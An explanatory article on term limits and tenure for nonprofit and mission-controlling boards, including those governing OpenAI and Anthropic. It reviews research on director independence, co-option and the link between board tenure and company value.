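# Term limits and director tenure on nonprofit and mission-controlling boards

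## What are terms, term limits and tenure, and which boards guard a mission?

A term limit is a rule that caps how long a person may sit on a board. Organisations let board members stay for anywhere from a few years to life. The choice matters more when a board has legal power over a company to keep it to a stated purpose. Boards of this kind now oversee OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence, and few people outside these boards can correct the membership if members stay too long or turn over too fast.

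### What a board does and who chooses it

A board of directors is ultimately responsible for an organisation. The *Nonprofit Corporations* chapter of the Code of the District of Columbia defines a nonprofit's board as the group of individuals responsible for managing its activities and affairs, whatever the group is called. In practice most boards hand the daily work to a chief executive and keep certain powers for themselves. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015), an international standard last revised in 2023, sets out those powers for listed companies. The board selects and, when necessary, replaces the chief executive. It guides strategy, reviews budgets and oversees large acquisitions and sales. It also monitors the managers by watching the accounts, risks, legal compliance and conflicts of interest.

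Directors who monitor a chief executive must be able to disagree with that person. Codes and stock-exchange rules therefore call for independent directors, meaning those with no employment, financial or family tie to the company that the applicable rules count as compromising. The OECD sees a particular role for them where managers' interests may differ from the company's, such as in decisions about executive pay, succession and takeover defences. It adds that many jurisdictions limit how long a director can serve and still count as independent. A director who exceeds the limit loses that status but does not necessarily have to leave the board.

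A nonprofit has no shareholders to elect its board, and most American states let the founders decide how directors are chosen. Brakman Reiser explains in *Dismembering Civil Society* that founders can create a body of members who elect the board and approve other major decisions, or they can let the directors reappoint themselves and name their own successors. Most nonprofit boards are of the second kind, called self-perpetuating boards, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit*. Founders can also name a "designator", a person or organisation that can appoint and remove one or more directors but has no other power unless the governing documents grant it.

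### Terms, limits, retirement ages and tenure

A term is the fixed period for which a board member is elected or appointed. A member whose term is renewable can serve another if re-elected or reappointed, but a single term cannot be renewed. A term limit caps the number of terms or the total years a member may serve.

A board can have short terms and no limit on how many a director may serve. The California Corporations Code's *§ 5220* generally restricts an elected director's nonprofit board term to four years, or six if the corporation has no voting members, and sets it at one year if the articles and bylaws give no length. It does not cap the number of terms, so a director can serve for forty years through repeated re-election. On a self-perpetuating board, the directors themselves hold the vote. A reader of Nonprofit Issues complained that directors in the reader's town stayed on year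 after year by voting for each other, and was told that a self-perpetuating board may lawfully do this. Under the California section, directors also normally remain in office after their terms end until a successor takes the seat, even without a new vote. *Terms and Term Limits*, by BoardSource, an organisation that advises nonprofit boards, reports that 95% of boards in its latest survey had terms and 54% had term limits.

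A term limit, if a board has one, may apply to lifetime service or only to consecutive service. Under a lifetime limit, a member who has served the permitted years can never return. Under a consecutive limit, the member can return after a break, and a longer required break makes the limit stricter. A North Carolina State Bar rule for one of its boards allows two full three-year terms in a row and then requires at least three years off. The bylaws in *Board Recommendation and Selection Process*, from the civil-liberties group ACLU of Minnesota, allow nine consecutive years and then require one year off. A member who returned at every opportunity could serve two of every three years on the North Carolina board and nine of every ten on the Minnesota board.

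Exceptions loosen these limits further. The North Carolina rule does not count time a member spends on the board before their first full term. The Minnesota bylaws extend a director's last term by up to four years so they can serve as incoming chair, chair and past chair, which means a director can serve thirteen years instead of nine.

A mandatory retirement age requires directors to leave at a set age, however long they have served. If the age is 75, a director who joins at 45 can stay for thirty years and one who joins at 70 for five. Large American listed companies use retirement ages far more often than term limits. *S&P 500 Board Practices Benchmarking* (Morrison, 2025), which summarises figures from the executive-search firm Spencer Stuart, reports that about 66% of S&P 500 boards had a retirement age, most commonly 75, while 10% had term limits, two thirds of which were fifteen years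 or longer. Retirement ages are becoming rarer and higher. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2025 U.S. Board Index* (2025) reports that 73% of boards had one in 2015, and that 64% of the boards that still have one now set it at 75 or above.

A mandatory retirement age usually doesn't determine when a director leaves. New independent directors in Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026) were 60 years old on average, so they could serve about 15 years before reaching a retirement age of 75. Among departing directors whose boards had a mandatory retirement age, 55% left more than three years before reaching it, and 32% stayed until that age or later.

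Tenure is the time a member has served so far, and average tenure is the mean across a board's members. Average tenure for independent directors of S&P 500 companies was 7.8 years in 2025, according to Morrison's summary. These directors are still serving, so the average understates how long they will eventually stay. In Spencer Stuart's 2026 count, departing independent directors had served 11.3 years on average.

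### Boards that guard a mission

A mission-controlling board is a nonprofit board, trust or independent board with legal power over a company, held so that the company keeps to a stated purpose. The basic forms are these:

- **A nonprofit parent.** The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of the for-profit OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.
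- **A purpose trust.** Trustees manage it for a stated purpose instead of for named beneficiaries. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors.
- **An independent board inside a subsidiary.** The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's belongs wholly to The Magnum Ice Cream Company, yet has a separate board with power to protect its social mission and brand integrity, as Ben & Jerry's' *How We're Structured* explains.

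A company can have outside investors and still keep such an arrangement. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026 and that the trust kept its authority to appoint most of the board. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a limit could apply to the guardians, to the company directors they choose, or to both.

Guardians may also choose one another. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic as its lawyers on the design of its trust, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic picked the first trustees. Sitting trustees appoint later ones, much as a hospital's directors would, after consulting the company. Trustees serve one-year terms, so their peers reconsider each of them every year, and only those peers have a vote.

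The weakness of any self-perpetuating board is that no outsider can vote to replace a member who has stayed too long. Shareholders can do this in a company, as can the voting members of a nonprofit that has them. Unless a term limit or retirement age intervenes, a long tenure on a self-perpetuating board ends when the member chooses to leave or colleagues decline to renew it. Those colleagues have worked with the member for years and will want the member's vote when their own terms run out. The risk is entrenchment, which means that members are so secure in their positions that they no longer answer to anyone for how they use them.

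Legal scholars disagree about how much outside voters would help. *Members as Monitors*, a survey of nonprofit membership statutes in fifty-one American jurisdictions, concludes that voting members have the information, the influence and arguably the incentive to hold a nonprofit to account. Dent (2014) describes an opposing view from company law, "director primacy", whose supporters think that shareholders have conflicting aims, know too little, and push directors to sacrifice a company's long-term health for its share price. Dent points out that if they are right, nonprofit boards, which have no shareholders to please, should be models of wise long-term management.

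The case for a mission-controlling board depends on some version of the director-primacy argument, because guardians would protect a mission poorly against investors who could vote them out. But without those votes, a term limit or the guardians' own restraint has to provide the check that elections provide on other boards.

### How a limit turns into turnover

A board's term limit determines how quickly its membership changes if every member serves in full and starting dates are spread evenly across the years. On a board with *n* seats and a limit of *L* years, each seat changes hands once every *L* years, so *n*/*L* seats open each year. At any moment, members' tenures are spread evenly between zero and *L*, so average tenure is *L*/2.

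With nine seats and a nine-year limit, one seat opens each year. Just after the annual change, members have served 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8 years, an average of 4. Just before the next change, they have served 1 to 9 years, an average of 5. The average over the year is 4.5. Other limits on the same nine seats give the following results.

| Limit (years) | Seats opening per year | Average tenure (years) | Years to replace five of the nine |
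|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 0.6 | 7.5 | 8.3 |

The last column shows how long a group that holds all nine seats keeps its majority if outsiders fill every vacancy. Under a nine-year limit, that is about five years. A group with five of the nine seats loses its majority as soon as an outsider replaces one of its members, which happens within about two years if its members' starting dates are spread evenly among those of the other directors.

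A term can expire without opening a seat. If the nine members serve three-year terms under the nine-year limit, three terms expire each year, but only one of those three members has reached the limit, and the other two can stand again.

On real boards, some members leave early, which raises the number of openings and lowers average tenure. Suppose that half of those who join the nine-seat board leave after three years and half stay for nine. Mean completed service is then six years, so 1.5 seats (9/6) open each year instead of one, and average tenure drops from 4.5 years to 3.75. That is more than half the six-year mean because people who stay longer fill more of the seats at any given time. The nine-year members hold three quarters of the seats, with an average tenure of 4.5 years, and the three-year members hold the rest, with an average of 1.5. In general, if *S* is the service a member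 completes, the number of openings per year is *n*, the number of seats, divided by the mean of *S*, and average tenure is the mean of *S*² divided by twice the mean of *S*.

The S&P 500 figures fit this pattern. If every director served 11.3 years, the average for those who left in 2026, the average tenure of sitting directors would be about 5.7 years. The average in Morrison's summary is higher, at 7.8 years, as one would expect when some directors stay far longer than others, and 17% of those who left had served at least fifteen years. Turnover is also slow. Spencer Stuart counted 364 new independent directors in 2026, equal to 7% of all 5,204 directors, or about 0.7 per board. At that rate, a board would need roughly fourteen years to replace everyone. The true figure is somewhat lower because the total includes executives on the board and the count of new directors does not.

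Clustered starting dates disrupt regular turnover more than early departures do. Nine founding members who begin on the same day under a nine-year limit may produce no openings for nine years and then nine at once. A mass resignation can cause the same problem later. If five members leave together and their successors all start full terms at the same time, the successors reach the limit together. The usual remedy is to stagger the terms by giving the first members terms of different lengths, so that they end in different years. BoardSource advises that no more than half of a board's terms, and preferably a third, should expire at the same time.

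Even a well-staggered board loses experience with each departure. Just before the annual change, the members of the nine-seat board have 45 years of service between them, and the one who leaves takes nine of those years, a fifth of the total. The board also loses some institutional memory, which is its knowledge of past decisions, promises and warnings, and the reasons for them. Minutes preserve some of it. For the rest, a new member has to ask longer-serving colleagues or the chief executive, whom the new member is supposed to monitor.

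Long service also has drawbacks. Over the years a director may become friends with the managers, or may have voted for decisions that now need scrutiny. BoardSource warns of stagnation, and of power settling in a small group that intimidates new members. A board that lets its members stay longer gains knowledge but may lose independence.

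## Do directors become less independent the longer they serve?

Some directors probably become less independent the longer they serve, but length of service predicts their behaviour less reliably than tenure rules imply. Researchers disagree even about whether long-serving directors pay chief executives more or less. The best evidence that directors become less independent over time comes from a narrow setting, executives' trading in their own company's shares. Other research suggests that tenure matters less than whether a director joined the board before or after the chief executive took office. If that is right, a term limit can make a board less independent by removing directors who were there before the chief executive.

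### How independence could wear away

The simplest explanation for why directors might become less independent is friendship. A director who has worked with a chief executive for fifteen years may find it painful to cut that person's pay or vote to dismiss them. *The "New Insiders"* (Nili, 2016) argues that social ties tighten with time and that American independence rules ignore this. *Are Longer-tenured Independent Directors Less Effective Monitors?* (Gao and Huang, 2017) found some direct evidence in independent directors' memberships of the same leisure clubs and charities as the company's executives. Directors who joined the board without such a connection were more likely to have one the longer they served. Some directors are friends with the chief executive before they join. *External Networking* (Fracassi and Tate) found that companies with more powerful chief executives were more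 likely to appoint directors who already had ties to them. A term limit does not prevent a chief executive from having one friend on the board replaced by another.

Directors may also defend their own past decisions. Someone who approved an acquisition ten years ago can't criticise it now without admitting a mistake, and the longer directors serve, the more of the company's position results from their own votes. One finding in *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) counts against this idea. Boards with more independent directors from before the chief executive's arrival responded more strongly to poor performance. Choosing a chief executive is among the biggest decisions a board makes, so if directors defended their past decisions, those who made the choice should have been slow to reverse it.

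A third possibility is that directors come to rely on the fees and standing of the seat. Yermack (2002), in *Remuneration, Retention, and Reputation Incentives for Outside Directors*, found that board members at the most successful Fortune 500 companies earned millions of dollars within their first five years. Nili argues that the chance to serve for a long time makes directors depend on management for re-election. That pressure should be weaker in a director about to retire than in a new one who hopes to serve for many years. Shareholdings, by contrast, can grow with tenure, and Mielcarz and Osiichuk (2025), in *The Independence–Tenure Tradeoff in the Boardroom*, suggest that directors with large holdings may avoid scrutiny that would lower the share price in the short term.

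Finally, a director can remain honest and financially secure and still come to see the business as its managers do. Hill and Nili argue in *Independence Reconceived* (2023) that boards must avoid rubber-stamping even decisions that managers make in good faith, so a lack of ties to management is a poor test of independence. Gao and Huang found that the longer independent directors served, the more often they bought or sold the company's shares at the same time as its executives. Gao and Huang interpret this as a sign that the two groups' beliefs converge. It could also mean that directors had learned more of what the executives knew, since the directors' share purchases became more profitable with tenure.

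### Why long service could strengthen oversight

After ten years on a board, a director relies less on the chief executive for information. The director can compare this year's forecast with earlier ones and remember which explanations turned out to be wrong. Long service may also give a director more reason to object. Ying Dou, a finance researcher quoted in UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of holding on to your board members*, argues that a long-serving director's reputation is closely tied to the company's success, so the director works harder to protect it. A director with an established name would also be harmed less by losing the seat. Gao and Huang cite research by Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2015), who found that independent directors tend to wait until late in their tenure to challenge management, and that other companies then reward them with board seats.

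Companies disproportionately choose long-serving directors as lead independent director, the person who heads the board's independent members, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *On Long-Tenured Independent Directors* (2017). Boards therefore seem to value experience, but they may choose these directors either because they trust the directors' judgement or because they want a comfortable colleague.

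### What long-serving directors do

Vafeas (2003), in *Length of Board Tenure and Outside Director Independence*, tested the two accounts, calling them the "management-friendliness" and "expertise" hypotheses. The study compared outside directors who had served at least twenty years with the rest. The long-serving directors were almost twice as likely to work in a profession affiliated with management, and more likely to sit on the committees that nominate directors and set executive pay. Chief executives earned more when these directors sat on the pay committee, especially if the chief executive was powerful. Vafeas concluded that directors need term limits. But the finding about professions is weak evidence that directors become less independent over time, since most people have a profession before they join a board. The finding would fit equally well if directors who start out close to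 management serve longest.

Dou, Sahgal and Zhang (2015), in *Should Independent Directors Have Term Limits?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, and looked at independent directors who had served at least fifteen years. These directors attended more meetings and sat on more committees. UNSW BusinessThink reports the size of the main effects:

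- One more long-serving director on the pay committee went with about 3.2% lower pay for the chief executive.
- One more on the audit committee went with a probability of intentional misreporting about 25% lower than at companies with no such director on that committee.

Companies with more long-serving directors were also more likely to replace a chief executive after poor share performance. They made fewer but better acquisitions.

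Vafeas thus disagrees with Dou and colleagues about the same committee and the same outcome, perhaps partly because Vafeas set the threshold for long service five years higher. Dou and his co-authors' paper didn't test for a best length of service, but he told UNSW BusinessThink that they thought it was 21 years, because after that the risk of capture by management probably outweighs the value of more experience. Vafeas's long-serving group starts at almost exactly 21 years.

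Nili's data cover how long directors stay rather than what they do, and they show that tenure at S&P 500 companies rose steadily over about twelve years. Nili attributes the rise to rules that forced companies to replace executives on their boards with independent directors. Companies responded by keeping some outsiders long enough to acquire an insider's knowledge and ties, and Nili calls these directors "new insiders". Chief Executive's *Surprisingly, Director Tenure Remains Long at Most Companies* reports that the share of the biggest American companies where most directors had served at least ten years rose from 11% in 2005 to 24% in 2015. The rise later levelled off. *Board Refreshment Trends at S&P 1500 Firms* (Lukomnik, 2017) put average tenure at 8.4 years in 2008, 9 in 2013 and 8.7 in 2016.

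Nili would let directors stay on the board but, after a set number of years, stop counting them as independent for the audit and pay committees. However, if Dou and colleagues are right, long-serving directors do the most good on those two committees.

Mielcarz and Osiichuk studied 3,141 listed companies in 59 countries from 2003 to 2018. They measured "excess tenure", the board's average tenure minus the length of one term. Each additional year of excess tenure was associated with 0.7% higher executive pay, or about $62,000 at the median company. The quarter of boards with the longest excess tenure paid executives 4.3% more than the others. The share of independent directors made almost no difference to this pattern.

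The same authors also argue that long-serving boards hold managers less accountable for poor results, but their evidence for this is weaker. After disappointing earnings, managers' pay fell by about 6.1% in the third of the sample with the shortest excess tenure and 4.3% in the third with the longest. The gap is smaller than its margin of error, so it may not reflect growing leniency. In the middle third, pay fell by only 1.3%, which the authors could not distinguish from no change, so leniency did not rise steadily with tenure.

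Their results on departures need similar care. Each extra year of excess tenure went with about 4% lower odds that a senior manager would leave in a given year. In the tenth of the sample with the longest excess tenure, the odds were 43% lower. To test whether long-serving boards protect managers after bad earnings, they multiplied excess tenure by an indicator for bad earnings. But they left out the separate effects of tenure and of bad earnings, so the test cannot distinguish boards that protect managers after a bad year from boards whose managers rarely leave in any year. The result is also statistically significant only at the 10% level, the loosest of the usual thresholds.

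Gao and Huang studied how well boards stop executives from exploiting private information when trading their own company's shares, a task that shareholders watch less closely than pay or dismissals. In a sample of 2,530 S&P 1500 companies from 1998 to 2014, executives' trades became more profitable as the independent directors' tenure grew. Executives also traded more often outside the periods that company policy treats as safe. The directors' own purchases became more profitable too, so they seem to have known more and intervened less. The pattern was weaker at companies with explicit trading rules, which left the board less discretion, and at those with a large shareholder on the board.

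### Who arrived first

Coles and colleagues call a director "co-opted" if the director joined the board after the current chief executive took office. A board's co-opted share is the fraction of its directors who are co-opted. They reason that chief executives influence who joins, even when a committee of independent directors formally makes the choice, and that new directors feel some loyalty in return. Directors who joined before the chief executive took office don't owe their seats to that person.

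The authors studied S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were independent by the usual definition, but 47% of the board was co-opted, and only about a third of directors were both independent and from before the chief executive's time. Three results stand out:

- **Dismissal.** Boards are normally more likely to force out a chief executive after poor share returns. When the co-opted share rose from its average of 47% to 79%, an increase of one standard deviation, this response shrank by almost two thirds. On a fully co-opted board it nearly disappeared.
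- **Pay.** The same increase went with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 a year.
- **Formal independence.** Co-opted directors who met the usual definition of independence also went with weaker monitoring, and the overall share of independent directors explained little.

The dismissal measure is rough because it includes every departure before age 60, and some of those chief executives will have left for a better job.

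When the same study replaced the co-opted share with directors' average tenure, tenure had no effect on dismissals or investment, and boards with longer-serving directors paid the chief executive less. These results agree with those of Dou and colleagues but conflict with those of Vafeas and of Mielcarz and Osiichuk.

A later paper, *Not clawing the hand that feeds you*, found that co-opted boards were less likely to adopt clawbacks, which let a company recover pay from executives. Co-option may also have benefits. *The bright side of co-opted boards* found more innovation at companies with such boards, apparently because managers worried less about losing their jobs if a risky project failed. The same job security may also encourage chief executives to take foolish risks.

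Boards gradually become less independent of the chief executive, even without term limits. Graham, Kim and Leary (2017), in *CEO Power and Board Dynamics*, used records from 1918 to 2011 and found that board independence rose in the year a company hired a new chief executive, then declined with each year they stayed.

### How a term limit can raise the co-opted share

Suppose a chief executive has been in office for five years, and the company's nine directors have served 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 years. Three of them joined after the chief executive, so the co-opted share is 33%. The average tenure of all nine is 8.1 years, close to the S&P 500 average.

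The board now adopts a nine-year limit that takes effect at once. The four directors who have served ten years or more leave, and four new ones join. Average tenure falls to 2.3 years, but the co-opted share rises to 78%, because seven of the nine directors joined under the current chief executive. A year later, the director who had served eight years reaches the limit and is replaced, bringing the number of co-opted directors to eight. Two years after that, the last director from before the chief executive's time leaves too.

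Without the limit, a board with the typical S&P 500 turnover of 0.7 seats a year would have replaced about two directors in those three years. Even if both departing directors had joined before the chief executive took office, the co-opted share would be 56% instead of 100%.

The immediate jump from 33% to 78% is large by the standards of Coles and colleagues' data. If co-option causes the differences they found, which is uncertain, their estimates imply that the chief executive would be paid about 10% more and that the board would respond to poor returns only about a third as strongly as the average board.

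Phasing in the limit slows the change but does not prevent it. If starting dates are evenly spread and every director serves to the limit, the co-opted share equals the chief executive's years in office divided by the limit, up to 100%.

| Term limit (years) | Co-opted share after 3 years | After 6 years | After 9 years | After 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 33% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
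| 12 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 15 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

A chief executive who outlasts the term limit will always have a fully co-opted board. Chief executives in Coles and colleagues' sample had been in office for 8.1 years on average, so this would be common under a six-year limit and rare under a fifteen-year one. Replacing a director who predates the chief executive raises the co-opted share, and replacing a co-opted director leaves it unchanged, so the share cannot fall until a new chief executive resets it to zero.

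The calculation counts every newcomer as loyal to the chief executive, but newcomers' loyalty depends on who chooses them. Cai, Nguyen and Walkling, in *Director Appointments*, examined 9,923 appointments from 2003 to 2014 and found that 69% of new directors had professional ties to the sitting board, compared with only 13% of potential candidates. Investors reacted less favourably when the tie was to the chief executive. Keeping the chief executive off the nominating committee may not be enough to make newcomers independent. Among the companies Coles and colleagues studied, the share with the chief executive on that committee, or with no such committee, fell from about 54% in 1998 to 1.9% in 2010, and their results held after they accounted for this. However, on a self-perpetuating board that chooses successors without consulting the chief executive, arriving late would be much weaker evidence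 of loyalty.

### Directors who stay differ from those who leave

Most of these studies compare long-serving directors with newer ones, or companies with many long-serving directors to companies with few. Such comparisons can make directors seem to become less independent over time when none has changed, because critical directors may leave sooner. Suppose half of all new directors are deferential and half are critical, and each year 90% of the deferential directors stay on but only 80% of the critical ones do. After ten years, 35% of the deferential directors and 11% of the critical ones remain, so about three quarters of the ten-year directors are deferential.

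A term limit would remove those long-serving directors, but it would not fix the process that selected them. If management decides which directors stay, it can probably influence who replaces the ones who leave. On a board where management has no such influence, long service might do little harm.

Selection can also make long service look more beneficial than it is. If boards drop members who miss meetings, the long-serving directors whom Dou and colleagues found to be diligent may have been diligent from the start. Age is unlikely to explain their better attendance, since Masulis, Wang and colleagues found in *Directors Older and Wiser or Too Old to Govern* that older independent directors attend less often and are less likely to serve on key committees. Company performance may also explain the departures that Mielcarz and Osiichuk counted. They report that companies where managers left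 also replaced many directors, often during a bad period. Managers and directors may both be more likely to stay when the company is doing well.

Gao and Huang come closest to showing that individual directors change. At companies where no independent director left or joined, executives' trades became more profitable as the independent directors served longer. The trend held after they accounted for the executives' own tenure. But the published version of their paper, *Independent Director Tenure and Corporate Governance* (2023), claims only an association between long tenure and weaker governance.

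Two studies, one by Gao and Huang and the other by Coles and colleagues, tried to separate cause from correlation by using the same rule change. In the early 2000s, American stock exchanges began requiring listed companies to have a majority of independent directors on their boards. Companies that fell short had to add new directors, whether or not the companies were performing well. This shortened average tenure among their independent directors and also raised the share of co-opted directors. Gao and Huang found that executives' trading profits then fell, which suggests that the new directors improved oversight. Coles and colleagues found that co-option at these companies was associated with higher pay for the chief executive and, less certainly, with a weaker link between poor performance and dismissal. Their pay estimate was almost four times the one from their ordinary comparison and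 had a wide margin of error, so its size deserves little weight.

The two results are compatible. Gao and Huang found that executives' trading profits rose with director tenure only for directors who were neither co-opted nor connected to management when they joined. Directors who predate the chief executive may therefore start out more independent and lose some of that independence over the years, while co-opted directors have less to lose. When a term limit replaces a director who predates the chief executive with a co-opted one, the board becomes more independent only if the departing director had become less independent than the newcomer is at the start.

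## Is there a length of service at which boards oversee best?

The best-known estimate is that a listed company is worth most when its outside directors have served about ten years on average. That figure is too imprecise to justify an exact limit, and a ten-year average is very different from a ten-year maximum. Researchers also disagree about whether a board's average tenure matters or the benefit comes from one unusually long-serving director. The findings are harder to apply to mission-controlling boards, because the studies measure oversight mainly by a company's market value, and such a board may have good reason to give up some of that value.

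### Value rises with tenure, then falls

If directors learn quickly in their first years and become deferential only slowly, a study that compares long-serving directors with everyone else could find that long service helps or harms, depending on how many years it counts as long. Huang and Hilary (2018), in *Zombie board*, looked instead for an effect that changes as tenure lengthens. They followed 2,222 companies in the S&P 1500 from 1998 to 2010 and calculated the average tenure of each board's outside (non-executive) directors. The typical figure was 8.2 years, and half of the observations lay between 5.7 and 10 years.

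They measured company value by Tobin's Q, which is roughly the market value of a company's shares plus its debts, divided by the value of its assets in its accounts. The sample average was 1.73, so investors valued the average company at 73% more than the accounting value of its assets. Q rose with average tenure up to about ten years and then fell. When average tenure rose from five years to seven, Q tended to be higher by 0.022, or 2.7% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely companies differ). For an average company worth $10 billion, that is about $130 million. When average tenure fell from thirteen years to eleven, Q tended to be higher by 1.3% of a standard deviation.

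Huang and Hilary compared each company with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between companies. They also controlled for about two dozen other factors, including size, recent growth and the chief executive's tenure. But a typical board's average tenure varied by only about 1.7 years around its own mean, so the shape of the curve is inferred from small changes at many companies.

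The method also works only if companies' average board tenure is often longer or shorter than what suits them best. If every company already kept its average tenure at the best level, none could gain by changing it and no curve would appear. Huang and Hilary think such mismatches are common. A company that loses a director cannot hire a replacement with ten years' experience of the company, and it may find it awkward to dismiss someone who has stayed too long.

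If the explanation is learning followed by deference, a board's decisions should follow the same curve. Huang and Hilary found that they did:

- **Acquisitions.** Across 2,884 acquisitions, the buyer's share price reacted best to the announcement when the board's average tenure was moderate.
- **Financial reporting.** Three measures of the quality of accounts rose and then fell with tenure. The likelihood that a company would later have to correct its accounts fell and then rose.
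- **Pay.** The chief executive's pay fell and then rose as tenure grew. Pay also followed the share price most closely at boards with moderate tenure.

### How to find the peak

The curve is a quadratic, in which *T* is average tenure in years:

value = *a* + *bT* + *cT*²

The first coefficient, *a*, covers everything unrelated to tenure. A positive *b* makes value rise at first, and a negative *c* bends the curve downwards. The gain from a little more tenure is *b* + 2*cT*, which shrinks as *T* grows. The peak comes where that gain reaches zero, at *T* = −*b*/(2*c*). Huang and Hilary's main estimates are *b* = 0.028 and *c* = −0.0014, so:

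*T* = 0.028 / (2 × 0.0014) = 10.0 years

By the same coefficients, a board loses little by being near the peak instead of at it. The loss is 0.0014 × *d*² at a distance of *d* years.

| Average tenure (years) | Loss of Q compared with ten years | Loss as a share of average Q |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 11 | 0.0014 | 0.1% |
| 8 or 12 | 0.0056 | 0.3% |
| 7 or 13 | 0.0126 | 0.7% |
| 5 or 15 | 0.0350 | 2.0% |

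A quadratic is always flat near its peak, because halving the distance from the peak cuts the loss to a quarter. The peak also moved between eight and eleven years when Huang and Hilary changed which other features they controlled for. These estimates give no reason to prefer nine years to ten or eleven. When Huang and Hilary grouped boards by average tenure instead of fitting a quadratic, boards averaging over eleven years had a Q 0.081 lower than those averaging eight to eleven. Boards averaging under eight years had a Q 0.036 lower than that middle group, a difference significant only at the 10% level.

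The turning point differs by outcome. The next table applies the formula to more of Huang and Hilary's coefficients. They published these to only a few decimal places. The last column shows how far that rounding could shift each result, though the statistical uncertainty is larger.

| Outcome | Turning point (years) | Range from rounding alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tobin's Q, highest | 10.0 | 9.5–10.6 |
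| Return on assets, highest | 10.7 | 10.3–11.0 |
| Market reaction to acquisitions, highest | 9.5 | 6.2–19.5 |
| Corrections to accounts, fewest | 10.2 | 9.2–11.4 |
| Caution in accounting, highest | 12.5 | 11.9–13.1 |
| Link between pay and share price, strongest | 11.8 | 11.2–12.4 |
| Chief executive's pay, lowest | 16.5 | 10.8–33.5 |

According to the estimates in the last row, boards whose directors average fifteen years of service pay their chief executives less than boards whose directors average five. This agrees with Dou and colleagues but conflicts with Mielcarz and Osiichuk.

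### A ten-year average needs a limit of about twenty years

If directors' starting dates are evenly spread and nobody leaves early, average tenure is half the term limit, so an average of ten years requires a limit of twenty. A nine-year limit produces an average of 4.5 years, at which Huang and Hilary's curve implies a Q about 2.4% below its peak for a typical company. The gap is about 1.3% with a twelve-year limit and about 0.5% with a fifteen-year limit. Early departures would increase each gap.

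Taken at face value, the finding counts against a nine-year limit. It also doesn't support the nine-year rules in governance codes, which apply to one director's service, not the board's average. But these losses are only a rough guide, because they come from companies that mostly chose how long to keep directors. A compulsory limit could have different effects.

### What sudden deaths can show

Success might lengthen tenure instead of the other way round, since shareholders have little reason to replace the directors of a thriving company. A struggling company may also keep its old directors because nobody else will join. Studying departures does not separate cause from effect either. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* found that companies did worse after an independent director left unexpectedly, but directors may leave because they see trouble coming.

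Sudden deaths provide a cleaner test because neither the company nor the director chooses their timing. Huang and Hilary identified 151 outside directors who died suddenly between 1998 and 2010. In the 73 cases where the death moved the board's average tenure away from ten years, the company's shares returned an average of 1.4 percentage points less over three days than the market's movements would predict. In the 78 cases where it moved the average towards ten years, they returned 1.0 percentage point more than predicted.

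A rise is surprising because investors usually regard the death of an independent director as a loss. *The Value of Independent Directors* (Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen, 2008) found that share prices fell by almost 1% on average after such deaths. It is hard to see how company performance could have produced Huang and Hilary's pattern, so the test is good evidence against reverse causation.

Investors' reactions to directors' deaths do not show that they cared about average tenure. Take a board with seven outside directors who average eight years. If a director who has served fourteen years dies, the average falls to seven, further from ten, but the board also loses an experienced member. If a director who has served two years dies, the average rises to nine, closer to ten, and the board loses only a beginner. Investors who valued experience and ignored averages would therefore react worse to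 the first death, as would investors who wanted an average near ten. Boards that already average more than ten years are more informative, because a veteran's death moves their average towards ten, but Huang and Hilary do not report them separately.

The size of the reaction is another reason for doubt. After a death, average tenure typically fell from 8.25 to 7.25 years. The main curve implies this would reduce Q by about 0.006, or roughly 0.5% of the share price if the company's debts equal half its assets. Share prices fell by 1.4%, nearly three times as much, even though the company can soon appoint a replacement. Investors were probably reacting partly to the loss of a particular person.

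Other research on sudden deaths looks at the individual director's tenure. *Do Investors Care About Director Tenure?* examined 274 deaths of outside directors and found that investors valued directors most between their seventh and eighteenth years. A passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Rah Firm Board Outsiders* reports that share prices fell less after an independent director's death if the director had long tenure. These results all reflect what investors believed within a few days of a death, and investors may misjudge how well a director was overseeing managers.

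Huang and Hilary also looked at company value in the year after 441 deaths, sudden or not, and found a steeper curve that peaked at about 8.4 years. This test is weaker than it appears because it compares companies with one another after a death, and a board whose directors average fourteen years of service afterwards probably had a similar average before. Most of the differences in tenure therefore come from the companies' earlier choices rather than from the deaths.

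### Fast-growing companies

Suslava, Livnat and colleagues (2019), in *Do Directors Have a Use-By Date?*, studied up to 3,800 American companies over twenty years. They too found that company value rose with the average tenure of independent directors, up to about nine years, and then declined. They measured value by the market-to-book ratio, which compares the market value of a company's shares with their value in the accounts.

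The nine-year figure comes from sorting companies into ten groups by average board tenure. Boards averaging about nine years had the highest valuations, 3% above their industry's median, while the newest boards were about 5% below it. The regressions in *Do Directors Have a Use-By Date?* imply different peaks. They use the logarithm of tenure and its square, with coefficients *b* and *c*, so the peak is at *e* raised to the power −*b*/(2*c*). That is between four and six years for a company's current value, depending on the control variables, and about twelve years for its value a year later. A bigger sample has not narrowed the estimate of the best length of service.

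The same study found that long tenure did more harm at fast-growing companies. Its coefficients put the peak for current value at these levels:

- **Research spending.** About 3.3 years for the quarter of companies that spent the largest share of their sales on research and development, and 6.1 years for the rest.
- **Sales growth.** About 3.4 years for companies whose sales grew faster than the median over the past year, and 7.0 years for the rest.

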